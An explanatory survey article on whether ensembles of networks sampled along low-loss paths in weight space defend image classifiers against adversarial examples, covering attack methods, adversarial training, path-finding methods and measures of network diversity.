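# Ensembles sampled along low-loss paths in weight space as a defence against adversarial examples

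## Adversarial examples, ensembles and low-loss paths

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, to which an attacker has added a small perturbation chosen to make a model misclassify it. Neural networks that classify images are highly vulnerable to such inputs. One proposed defence is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks into a single answer, in the hope that a perturbation made for one network will not work on the others. Two separately trained networks can usually be joined by a continuous curve in weight space along which every network is nearly as accurate as the two at the ends. Since 2018, defenders have been able to use such a curve, called a low-loss path, as a convenient source of networks for a whole ensemble.

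An ensemble's value as a defence depends on whether a perturbation that makes one network on the path label a cat as a dog also fools equally accurate networks further along. If the perturbation usually fools them too, the ensemble makes the same mistake and the extra networks add no protection. Otherwise, the other members may outvote the one that fails, at least when the attacker has targeted only that network.

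### Perturbation budgets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples in deep networks and found them for every network and every image they tried. They also observed transfer, in which an adversarial example made against one model also fools another. In their tests on handwritten digits, examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each caused 20.3% errors on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Examples made against the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger one. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors on either. The adversarial perturbations were close to the smallest that fooled the network they were made against, so larger ones would probably transfer more often.

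A precise definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the size of the change to the input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) starts from an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. A second valid image z is adversarial if the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than c and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole perturbation, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

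A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower a value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of an image at once. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for the same dataset.

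Real attackers need not stay within a norm budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined minimum, since a model that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### How the attacks work

Most attacks follow the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss with respect to its input. The loss measures how wrong the output is, so the gradient tells the attacker which way to push each pixel to make the output worse. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the attacker computes this gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by the full budget:

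x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. This crude step works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a short step along the sign of the gradient, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, recomputes the gradient and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The repetition makes the attack stronger. For one CIFAR-10 network, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov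 and colleagues, 2017) reports 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD at the same budget. These figures are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

PGD can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with real robustness. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

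- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which uses gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% accuracy, which alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect, but the rescaling-invariant attack reduced accuracy to zero. A measured robust accuracy is therefore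 an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has best survived such tests is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated afresh during training. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and moves to the next batch. The method is slow, because every update includes an attack, and it costs accuracy on clean images. The architecture that reached 95.2% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training reached 87.3% with adversarial training. When Croce and Hein compared defences in 2020,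 the most robust all relied on variants of this method, and the best CIFAR-10 model in their list kept 59.53% accuracy at 8/255. An ensemble that resisted attack without adversarial training would save a good deal, which explains much of the interest in path ensembles.

### Three kinds of attacker

The transfer attacker uses a single network, the surrogate, to make adversarial examples and sends them to the target. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), this attacker has full access to the surrogate's weights and gradients but no access to the target's, and never queries the target while preparing the attack. When the target is a path ensemble, the surrogate might be one leaked member, and the attacker might not know that the others exist.

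How well such attacks transfer depends on the method as well as on the pair of networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. Iterated FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but the same examples fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on only 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. GRA, a method designed for transfer, raised the rates for VGG-16 and the transformer to 84.6% and 46.3%. A defender who tests transfer with a weak method will therefore overrate the defence. The best choice of surrogate is less clear. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transfer, but with only ten surrogates, one from each tenth of the ranking, coefficients between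 −0.5 and 0.5 are weak evidence.

A white-box attacker of an ensemble has the weights and gradients of every member and the rule that combines their outputs. The attacker computes the gradient of the combined output's loss with respect to the image and runs PGD on the ensemble as if it were one large network.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model. If the defender picks a random ensemble member for each input, the attacker can average gradients over many draws; Croce and Hein average twenty at each step when they test randomised defences. Even with full access, a standard attack may stall on a flat loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*,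 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had tried their own adaptive attacks, and concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks.

Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that an attacker doesn't know about the defence. They call resistance to an uninformed attacker a bare minimum that gives no evidence of resistance to stronger ones. For example, suppose one linear classifier uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right half. An FGSM perturbation made against the first leaves the right half untouched, so it doesn't transfer to the second. But an attacker who knows both classifiers can perturb both halves at full strength, because an ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel separately, and each classifier is then as exposed as it would be alone. (Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker would have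 to divide the perturbation between the halves, and the ensemble would gain some robustness.) Low transfer means that a perturbation chosen for one network tends to miss the others, but a single perturbation may still fool them all.

The gap is large even for a single network. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on examples generated by the same seven-step PGD attack from three different networks. Accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 86.0% on examples from an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples from an independent, adversarially trained copy, and 50.0% on examples generated using the model's own gradients.

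### The discovery of low-loss paths

A network with a million weights is one point in a million-dimensional weight space, and the training loss is the height at each point. Training from different random starts ends at different low points. The loss is usually high along the straight line between two of them, which suggested that each lay in its own valley.

Two groups independently overturned this picture in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and looked for curves between them. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90% at the midpoint, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Along a path with a single bend, loss and error stayed nearly constant. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler,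 Veschgini and colleagues reached the same result with a method from molecular physics. The existence of low-loss paths between separately trained networks is called mode connectivity. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues extended the result from curves to low-loss regions of several dimensions.

The paths are not perfectly flat. Draxler and colleagues found that test error rose from an average of 8.5% at the ends to a maximum of 8.9% along the path for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, from 4.9% to 5.1% for a 100-layer DenseNet, and from 21.4% to 23.6% for a small network with one convolutional layer. They attribute the larger networks' flatter paths to spare capacity. Exchanging two hidden units, along with their connections, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes. In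 a very small network the loss must rise during the exchange, but one spare unit is enough to prevent this. The spare performs the second unit's function while the second takes on the first's, and the first then takes over from the spare.

The two networks joined in this example compute the same function, so an ensemble of them would behave like either one alone and give the defender no extra protection.

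### Combining outputs and averaging weights

There are two ways to merge networks from a path, and the literature sometimes uses the word "ensemble" for both. With weights θ₀ and θ₁ and a mixing share α, combining outputs means running both networks on the image and mixing their answers:

(1 − α) · f(x, θ₀) + α · f(x, θ₁)

Weight averaging mixes the weights first and runs the one network that results:

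f(x, (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁)

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) calls averaging weights a "weight-space ensemble" and lists as an advantage that it adds no computation when the model is in use. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging outputs when the networks differ only in a final linear layer, but in general the results are very different. Averaging the weights of the two VGG-16 networks above equally gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, which has 90% error, even though both networks work well and a defender can combine their outputs. Averaging weights succeeds in the fine-tuning case because one network was fine-tuned from the other and the networks on the straight line between them stay accurate.

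A path ensemble combines the outputs of networks sampled along the path. Averaging their weights instead produces a single network, with a single input gradient and no separate members whose predictions on a perturbed image could differ.

### The defender's argument

The case for path ensembles depends on three claims. The first is that networks at different points on a low-loss path use different internal computations to reach their answers. The second is that this difference makes an adversarial example made against one network less likely to transfer to the others. The third is that low transfer makes the ensemble as a whole robust.

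There is some early evidence that networks along a low-loss path differ internally. Using a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues paired one endpoint of a path with a network further along it and measured the pair's error as an ensemble. The error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along, and from four tenths onward the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints together. Copies of one function could not have produced that gain, so these paths do more than reshuffle units. But the test used only clean images. Two networks can make different mistakes on clean images and still have similar input gradients, in which case adversarial examples may transfer between them.

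In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on handwritten digits, each from a different random start, and combined them. FGSM examples designed against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Examples designed against just one member still gave 87.9%, so independent training provided almost no protection even against an attacker who knew only one network. The perturbations were large, at a quarter of the full pixel range, and smaller ones might have separated the two attackers more. The result is still discouraging for path ensembles, because networks from one path have no obvious reason to differ more than these twelve, which shared only their design and training data.

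## How networks are sampled along a low-loss path

Building a path ensemble requires a low-loss path to sample networks from. The curve-finding method of Garipov and colleagues starts with two trained networks and searches for a low-loss curve between them. Other methods build a connected family of networks, either during a single training run or starting from a network that already works. The choice of method affects how much compute the ensemble takes and how far apart its members can lie.

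### Curve finding

Garipov and colleagues train two networks from different random starts and then fix their weights, w₁ and w₂. They add a third set of weights of the same size, θ, which acts as a movable bend in the curve. The simplest curve of this kind is a polygonal chain, two straight segments that meet at θ:

φ(t) = 2 · [(0.5 − t) · w₁ + t · θ] for t from 0 to 0.5

φ(t) = 2 · [(1 − t) · θ + (t − 0.5) · w₂] for t from 0.5 to 1

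The quadratic Bézier curve is a smooth alternative:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₂

On both curves, t = 0 gives the first network and t = 1 the second. The chain passes through θ at its midpoint, while the Bézier curve bends towards θ without reaching it.

Only θ is trainable. The aim is a low average loss along the whole curve:

minimise over θ the average of L(φ(t)), with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

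Each update takes four steps:

1. Draw a value of t at random.
2. Mix w₁, θ and w₂ according to the formula, which gives one complete network.
3. Run a batch of training images through that network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights.
4. Multiply this gradient by the share of θ in the mix and use the result to update θ.

On the Bézier curve, the coefficient of the bend point θ is 2t(1 − t), so networks sampled near the middle affect its updates most, and those near the ends have little effect. Any training loss can replace L, and using the loss on adversarial examples gives a curve of adversarially trained networks.

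Drawing t uniformly differs slightly from drawing points uniformly along the length of the curve, because the curve can cover more distance over some ranges of t than over others. Garipov and colleagues drew t uniformly because drawing uniformly by length gives an average loss with no tractable gradient on a Bézier curve. On the curves they built, the two methods gave nearly equal average losses.

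Networks on a path with low training loss can still have high test error. On a polygonal chain between two wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss never exceeded 0.037, but test error reached 10.38% at the worst point, against about 4.5% at the ends. Test error on the Bézier curve between the same two networks stayed below 4.9%. A defender should therefore test each network before adding it to the ensemble.

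### Choosing samples that are far apart

The formulas give the shares of w₁, θ and w₂ in a sampled network, and the table lists these shares in that order.

| t | Bézier curve | Polygonal chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 / 0.18 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 / 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.80 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 / 0.48 / 0.36 | 0 / 0.80 / 0.20 |
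| 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

At t = 0.1 the network is still mostly the first endpoint and contains almost nothing of the second, so several samples taken between 0 and 0.1 would be near copies. On the Bézier curve, even samples as well separated as t = 0.4 and t = 0.6 have much in common, because nearly half of each comes from the same bend point, θ. A defender who wants three networks should take the two ends and the middle. The middle network is more distinct on the chain than on the Bézier curve, because on the chain it is θ, which contains no fixed share of either endpoint.

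The bend can lie far from both endpoints. For a 158-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the chain was 3.48 times as long as the straight line between its endpoints, so the bend was on average 1.74 times as far from each endpoint as the endpoints were from each other. The Bézier curve for the same architecture was 2.13 times as long as the straight line. More than one low-loss curve can join the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same VGG-16 endpoints, which lay 50 apart. Both bends started from the same point but finished 29.6 apart. A defender can therefore get another network by training another bend.

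Taking more samples from one curve helps much less than adding independently trained networks, because every network on the curve is a mix of the same three sets of weights. In an experiment with a 164-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 images, an ensemble of 50 networks evenly spaced along a polygonal chain had 21.03% error, about the same as an ensemble of three independently trained networks (21.01%). An ensemble of just the chain's two endpoints had 22.0%. Networks between the three defining points tended to be overconfident, and correcting for this lowered the 50-network ensemble's error to 20.7%.

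Distance in weight space is also only a rough guide to difference in behaviour. For example, an n-layer network might have no batch normalisation and use ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying the weights of every layer by a positive number t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ then multiplies the output scores by tⁿ, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Networks with different values of t can be far apart in weight space and still predict the same labels, so an adversarial example that fools one of them will fool the others. Curve finding avoids this path because the training loss rises along it, but a defender still can't judge an ensemble by weight distances alone.

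### Fast geometric ensembling

Curve finding requires two trained networks. In the same paper, Garipov and colleagues proposed fast geometric ensembling, which takes less computation and requires only one. They train a network normally for about 80% of the usual time, then switch to a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles of two to four epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For ResNets, the rate moves between 0.05 and 0.0005. While the rate is high, the weights change by large amounts and test error rises. As the rate falls, the weights converge to a nearby low-loss point, and they save a copy of the network for the ensemble when the rate reaches its minimum.

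The copies lie on a low-loss path even though no one trains a curve to connect them. When Garipov and colleagues joined successive copies with straight segments, loss stayed low along the whole chain and was lower between the copies than at the copies themselves.

On CIFAR-100, the method produced six ResNet-164 networks within the 150-epoch budget for training one. Their ensemble had 20.2% error, compared with 21.5% for a single network trained for the full budget. However, the six networks were less diverse than independently trained ones, which is a drawback for a defender. Two networks from the same run gave different predictions on 14.57% of test images, compared with 19.97% for two trained independently.

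### Learned lines and simplexes

In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021) train a line of networks from scratch. They begin with two sets of random weights, ω₁ and ω₂. For each batch they draw α between 0 and 1, run the network (1 − α) · ω₁ + α · ω₂, and compute the gradient of its loss. They update ω₁ with (1 − α) times this gradient and ω₂ with α times it. Unlike in curve finding, both ends move, and a single run produces a whole line of accurate networks. The same procedure works for Bézier curves and for simplexes (line segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts).

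With this loss alone, the networks on the line are accurate but too similar for an ensemble to gain much. Wortsman and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

β · cos²(ω₁, ω₂)

The penalty is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular, and those of independently trained networks nearly are. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ends of the line finished about 40 apart without the penalty and 127 apart with it, compared with about 173 for independently trained networks. With the penalty, a pair of networks from near opposite ends of the line came close to the accuracy of two independently trained networks, and sometimes matched or beat it.

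Their results also suggest that choosing samples deliberately works better than drawing them at random. An ensemble of six networks drawn at random from a simplex with six corners was less accurate than an ensemble of two networks from opposite ends of a line, probably because random draws fall mostly in the interior. In a uniform draw, the corner that contributes most makes up only about 41% of the network on average, so every member is a blend of much the same corners.

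Benton and colleagues start from one trained network and add corners one at a time. To place each new corner, they minimise

average loss of networks sampled from the simplex − λ · log(volume of the simplex)

The volume term keeps the new corner from collapsing onto the existing ones. On CIFAR-10, adding a corner took ten more epochs of training, compared with 200 to train a VGG-16 from scratch. Extending each of three independently trained VGG-16 networks to a triangle reduced the ensemble's error from about 6.2% to 5.7%. The ensemble drew on three separate triangles, so the result doesn't show how accurate an ensemble from a single connected family would be. Another method, functionally invariant paths, extends one trained network by moving its weights in directions that hardly change its outputs.

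### Straightening the path by reordering neurons

Two networks trained from different random starts may perform similar computations but with their neurons in a different order. For example, a neuron that detects vertical edges might be number 3 in one network and number 17 in the other. Averaging the two networks' weights then blends that neuron with an unrelated one, which helps explain why the loss is high on the straight line between the networks.

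Reordering the neurons of one network can fix this mismatch. Suppose a layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁, and the next layer has weights W₂. For any permutation matrix P, the changes

W₁′ = P · W₁, b₁′ = P · b₁, W₂′ = W₂ · Pᵀ

renumber the neurons without altering what the network computes. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes two ways to choose P. Weight matching looks for the order that brings the two networks' weights closest together, and activation matching pairs neurons by their activity on the same inputs. If the match is good enough, the straight line between the networks has low loss throughout, a property called linear mode connectivity. Researchers measure it by the loss barrier, the largest value along the line of

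L(λ · w₁ + (1 − λ) · w₂) − [λ · L(w₁) + (1 − λ) · L(w₂)]

A barrier near zero means that the loss never rises much above a straight interpolation between the losses at the ends.

Low barriers require wide networks. In earlier work on CIFAR-10, permutation succeeded only after researchers widened ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4. Zhan et al. (2025) proved in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that, for two-layer networks of large width m, the barrier left after permutation shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves it.

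At such widths the reordering may not be necessary. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the usual width. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points without reordering and by 5.1 with reordering by weight matching. Each setting had three merges and their results varied widely, so this difference isn't enough to conclude that reordering hurts, but the averaging clearly didn't depend on it.

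Their explanation is bad news for a defender who hopes to fill an ensemble from such a line. In very wide networks, the output of the averaged network is almost exactly proportional to the sum of the two endpoints' outputs. A middle network of this kind adds almost nothing to an ensemble that already contains both ends. For unequal mixes of L-layer networks, the theory gives the first endpoint a weight of

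λᴸ / (λᴸ + (1 − λ)ᴸ)

With ten layers and λ = 0.6, this is 98%, so a network slightly off the middle would behave almost like the nearer endpoint. Ito and colleagues tested the relation only at λ = 0.5 and on ordinary test images, and it might not hold on adversarial ones. If it does, a defender who samples along the whole line gets little more than the two endpoint networks. A straight path is convenient for weight averaging, but it may be less useful than a curved one for an ensemble.

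### More networks and newer architectures

If a defender reorders the neurons of networks B and C to match A, the lines from A to B and from A to C may have low loss while the line from B to C does not. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, found that search methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one low-loss region. Their method, which aligns all the networks together, kept the loss barriers between all pairs small.

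Transformers are the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) report that high barriers often remain between trained transformers after their neurons are reordered, because transformers have other symmetries as well. For example, rotating the vectors that pass from layer to layer leaves the output unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to cancel the rotation. By also searching over rotations and the order of attention heads, they found the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers, and between GPT-2 language models.

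Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that the PyTorch training script released with curve finding uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. When they trained VGG-16 twice this way, the cosine similarity between matching layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, whereas with different seeds it stayed below 0.08. When they then tried to connect two networks trained with different seeds, the training loss on the curve rose above 1.15. One failed curve is weak evidence against the method. Garipov and colleagues ran their own curve experiments in TensorFlow, so the fault in the PyTorch script doesn't show that their published endpoints were close together. But a defender who uses the script without changing the seed will build an ensemble from two closely related networks and may not notice.

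Tian and colleagues also retested the method from molecular physics that Draxler and colleagues used, which gradually bends a straight line between two networks to remove points of high loss. In four runs on ResNet-20, the highest training loss along the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. Their own method moves the first network towards the second in small steps, one group of layers at a time. After each step, it rescales the weights to restore their original variance and trains briefly until the loss is low again. On paths between ResNet-18 networks, the highest training loss was about 0.04, and results were consistent over at least ten pairs. The method also worked on newer designs such as MobileNet, EfficientNet and a compact transformer. On ResNet-18, however, test loss rose along the path even though training loss stayed low, so some networks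 along it may be poor ensemble members.

All of these image networks are classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, August 2026) reported the first low-loss paths for two other kinds of model: a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and NanoCLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match images with captions. Moving all the layers at once failed on both. Yao and colleagues had to work out the order in which to move the layers separately for each architecture, and replace plain gradient descent with the Adam optimiser. They didn't build ensembles from these paths.

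### What sampling costs

The methods differ most in how much training they need and how many sets of weights the defender must keep.

| Method | Training | Sets of weights stored |
|---|---|---|
| Curve finding (Garipov and colleagues) | Two full runs, then the bend, at usually less than 1.5 times the normal time per epoch | 3 |
| Fast geometric ensembling (Garipov and colleagues) | One run | One per network, 4 to 22 in their tests |
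| Learned line (Wortsman and colleagues) | About one run | 2 |
| Grown simplex (Benton and colleagues) | One run plus about 10 epochs per corner on CIFAR-10 | One per corner |
| Reordered neurons | Two full runs of very wide networks, plus the matching | 2 |
| Layer-wise path (Tian and colleagues) | Two full runs plus 21 hours on an H100 processor for ResNet-18 | One per network |

Some entries understate the computation needed. Benton and colleagues average the loss over five sampled networks at each update, so their epochs are slower than ordinary ones. Making a network 32 times wider multiplies its number of weights by roughly 1,000, because the number of connections between two layers grows with the square of the width. Fast geometric ensembling and the learned line are the obvious candidates for a defender with limited compute. The learned line has the advantage of a penalty that pushes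 its ends apart.

None of the methods reduces computation much at inference, when the ensemble classifies new images. Combining outputs requires running every member, so Benton and colleagues' 25 samples take 25 times as much computation as a single network. Wortsman and colleagues looked for a formula that would give the average output of all the networks along a line in one step, but they found one only for a restricted type of network and believe that none exists in general.

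Batch normalisation adds further computation. Many networks use it to rescale their internal activations with averages recorded during training, but a network newly sampled from a curve has no such averages. Garipov and colleagues compute them with an extra pass over the training data for each sampled network, and Benton and colleagues use 100 batches. For a fixed ensemble, the defender can do this once and store the results. Copies saved by fast geometric ensembling already have their own averages.

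This extra computation matters for the defence that Garipov and colleagues suggested in 2018, which was to answer each of an attacker's queries with a different network from the curve. Each answer would require running only one network, but a newly drawn network's averages would have to be computed first. A defender could prepare a few dozen networks in advance, but would then have fewer to draw from. Compact storage also carries a risk, because an attacker who steals the three sets of weights that define a curve can reconstruct every network on it.

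## How much networks on the same path differ inside

The argument for path ensembles depends on the claim that networks at different points on a low-loss path compute their answers differently. Distance in weight space doesn't show whether they do, so researchers run two networks on the same images and compare the results. Functional diversity is the difference between their predictions, and representational diversity is the difference between their internal activations. Two networks can differ greatly in their predictions but very little in their activations, or the reverse.

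### Disagreement between predictions

The simplest measure of functional diversity is disagreement, the share of N test images to which two networks give different labels:

(1/N) · Σ [f(xₙ, θ₁) ≠ f(xₙ, θ₂)]

The bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

Inaccurate networks disagree more simply because they make more mistakes. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, correct for this by dividing disagreement by the error rate of the sampled network. They also work out how often two networks with accuracies a and b would disagree on a task with C classes if their mistakes were unrelated:

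a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b) · (C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the last covers images that both get wrong but label differently. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if their mistakes were unrelated. Real networks disagree less, because some images are hard for all of them. The independently trained CIFAR-100 networks of Garipov and colleagues disagreed on about 20% of test images, compared with the roughly 38% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

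Disagreement is a seriously limited measure for a defender, because two networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, while an attacker starts from images that the target gets right. If two networks have 5% error each, they can disagree on at most 10% of images, and the measure gives no information about how they process the other 90%.

### Similarity between activations

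The most common measure of representational similarity is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. To compute it, run the same n images through both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. The matrix X has a row for each image and a column for each neuron of the first network, and Y does the same for the second. Subtract the mean from every column, then compute

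CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The same number comes from comparing two tables, one per network, that list how similar the network's activations are for every pair of images. CKA is therefore high when both networks treat the same images as alike, even if no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other.

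A small example has four images: a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. A "species" neuron gives them the values 1, 1, −1, −1, and a "colour" neuron gives them 1, −1, 1, −1.

| Layers compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Species neuron and colour neuron | 0 |
| Species neuron and a layer with both neurons | 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71 |
| Both neurons and the same two in reverse order | 1 |

Rotating a layer's activations, reordering its neurons or multiplying all the activations by the same positive number doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are images (if the activations have full rank). Convolutional networks often have layers this wide. *Enhancing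 Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) describes plain distance between two sets of activations as another poor guide to similarity in spaces with many dimensions.

CKA scores also depend on the images used to compute them. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) reports that CKA is less informative when computed on training images with only slight random noise, especially for networks whose training loss is almost zero. Blends of two training images gave more informative scores. CKA scores from experiments with different images are therefore hard to compare.

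### Why the two measures can conflict

In the example above, suppose one network has only the species neuron and another has both neurons, but the final layer of each uses only species. The networks give the same label to every image, although the CKA between their layers is 0.71. Now suppose each network has both neurons, so their CKA is 1, but one final layer uses species and the other uses colour. The networks disagree on the white cat and the black dog, which are half the images.

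In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) split a trained ResNet at one layer and rejoined the halves with a linear layer that initially left the activations unchanged. They then trained only this linear layer, penalising high CKA between the activations before and after it. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. When they instead joined the front of one ResNet to the back of another trained from a different random start, CKA at the join averaged 0.92. A low CKA can therefore come from a linear rearrangement that later layers undo, so low CKA between ensemble members doesn't prove that they compute differently.

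Hybrids of two separately trained ResNet-20 networks, joined by one trained linear layer, came close to the accuracy of the originals at most join points. The worst join, after the first convolution, still kept 80% of that accuracy. Even independently trained networks therefore seem to hold much the same information in a different arrangement, which limits how much diversity any sampling method can provide.

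### Following a path between two solutions

To measure how predictions change along a low-loss path, Fort and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from two random starts, reaching about 71% test accuracy. From points on the straight line between the two solutions, they lowered the training loss until they reached nearby low-loss networks, which formed a curved path between the solutions. They measured the accuracy of networks along this path and how often their predicted labels matched those of each endpoint.

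Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed from those of one endpoint to those of the other. This is good evidence that a low-loss path can contain networks that compute different functions. However, a network with 71% accuracy has far more room for its labels to change than a modern classifier would. Comparing a network in the middle with the endpoints also can't show whether it makes new mistakes or just gives the first endpoint's label on some images and the second's on the rest.

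Fort and colleagues also tested ways to get several networks from one solution that take less compute. They stepped away from the solution in random directions, switched off random neurons (dropout), or drew new weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights' values late in training. The diagonal version treats each weight separately, and the low-rank version keeps the main correlations between weights. For most of these methods, they used five networks each to compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each network's output probabilities lie from the group's average. Unlike disagreement, it also reflects differences in confidence. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 but tested them on images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

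| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Copies saved during one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank normal distribution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal normal distribution | 0.034 |

Sampling further from a solution increases disagreement but reduces accuracy. At a given accuracy, independently trained networks disagreed more than networks sampled around one solution by any of the methods. The gap grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks, so a sampling method that seems adequate on a small network may not be adequate on a large one.

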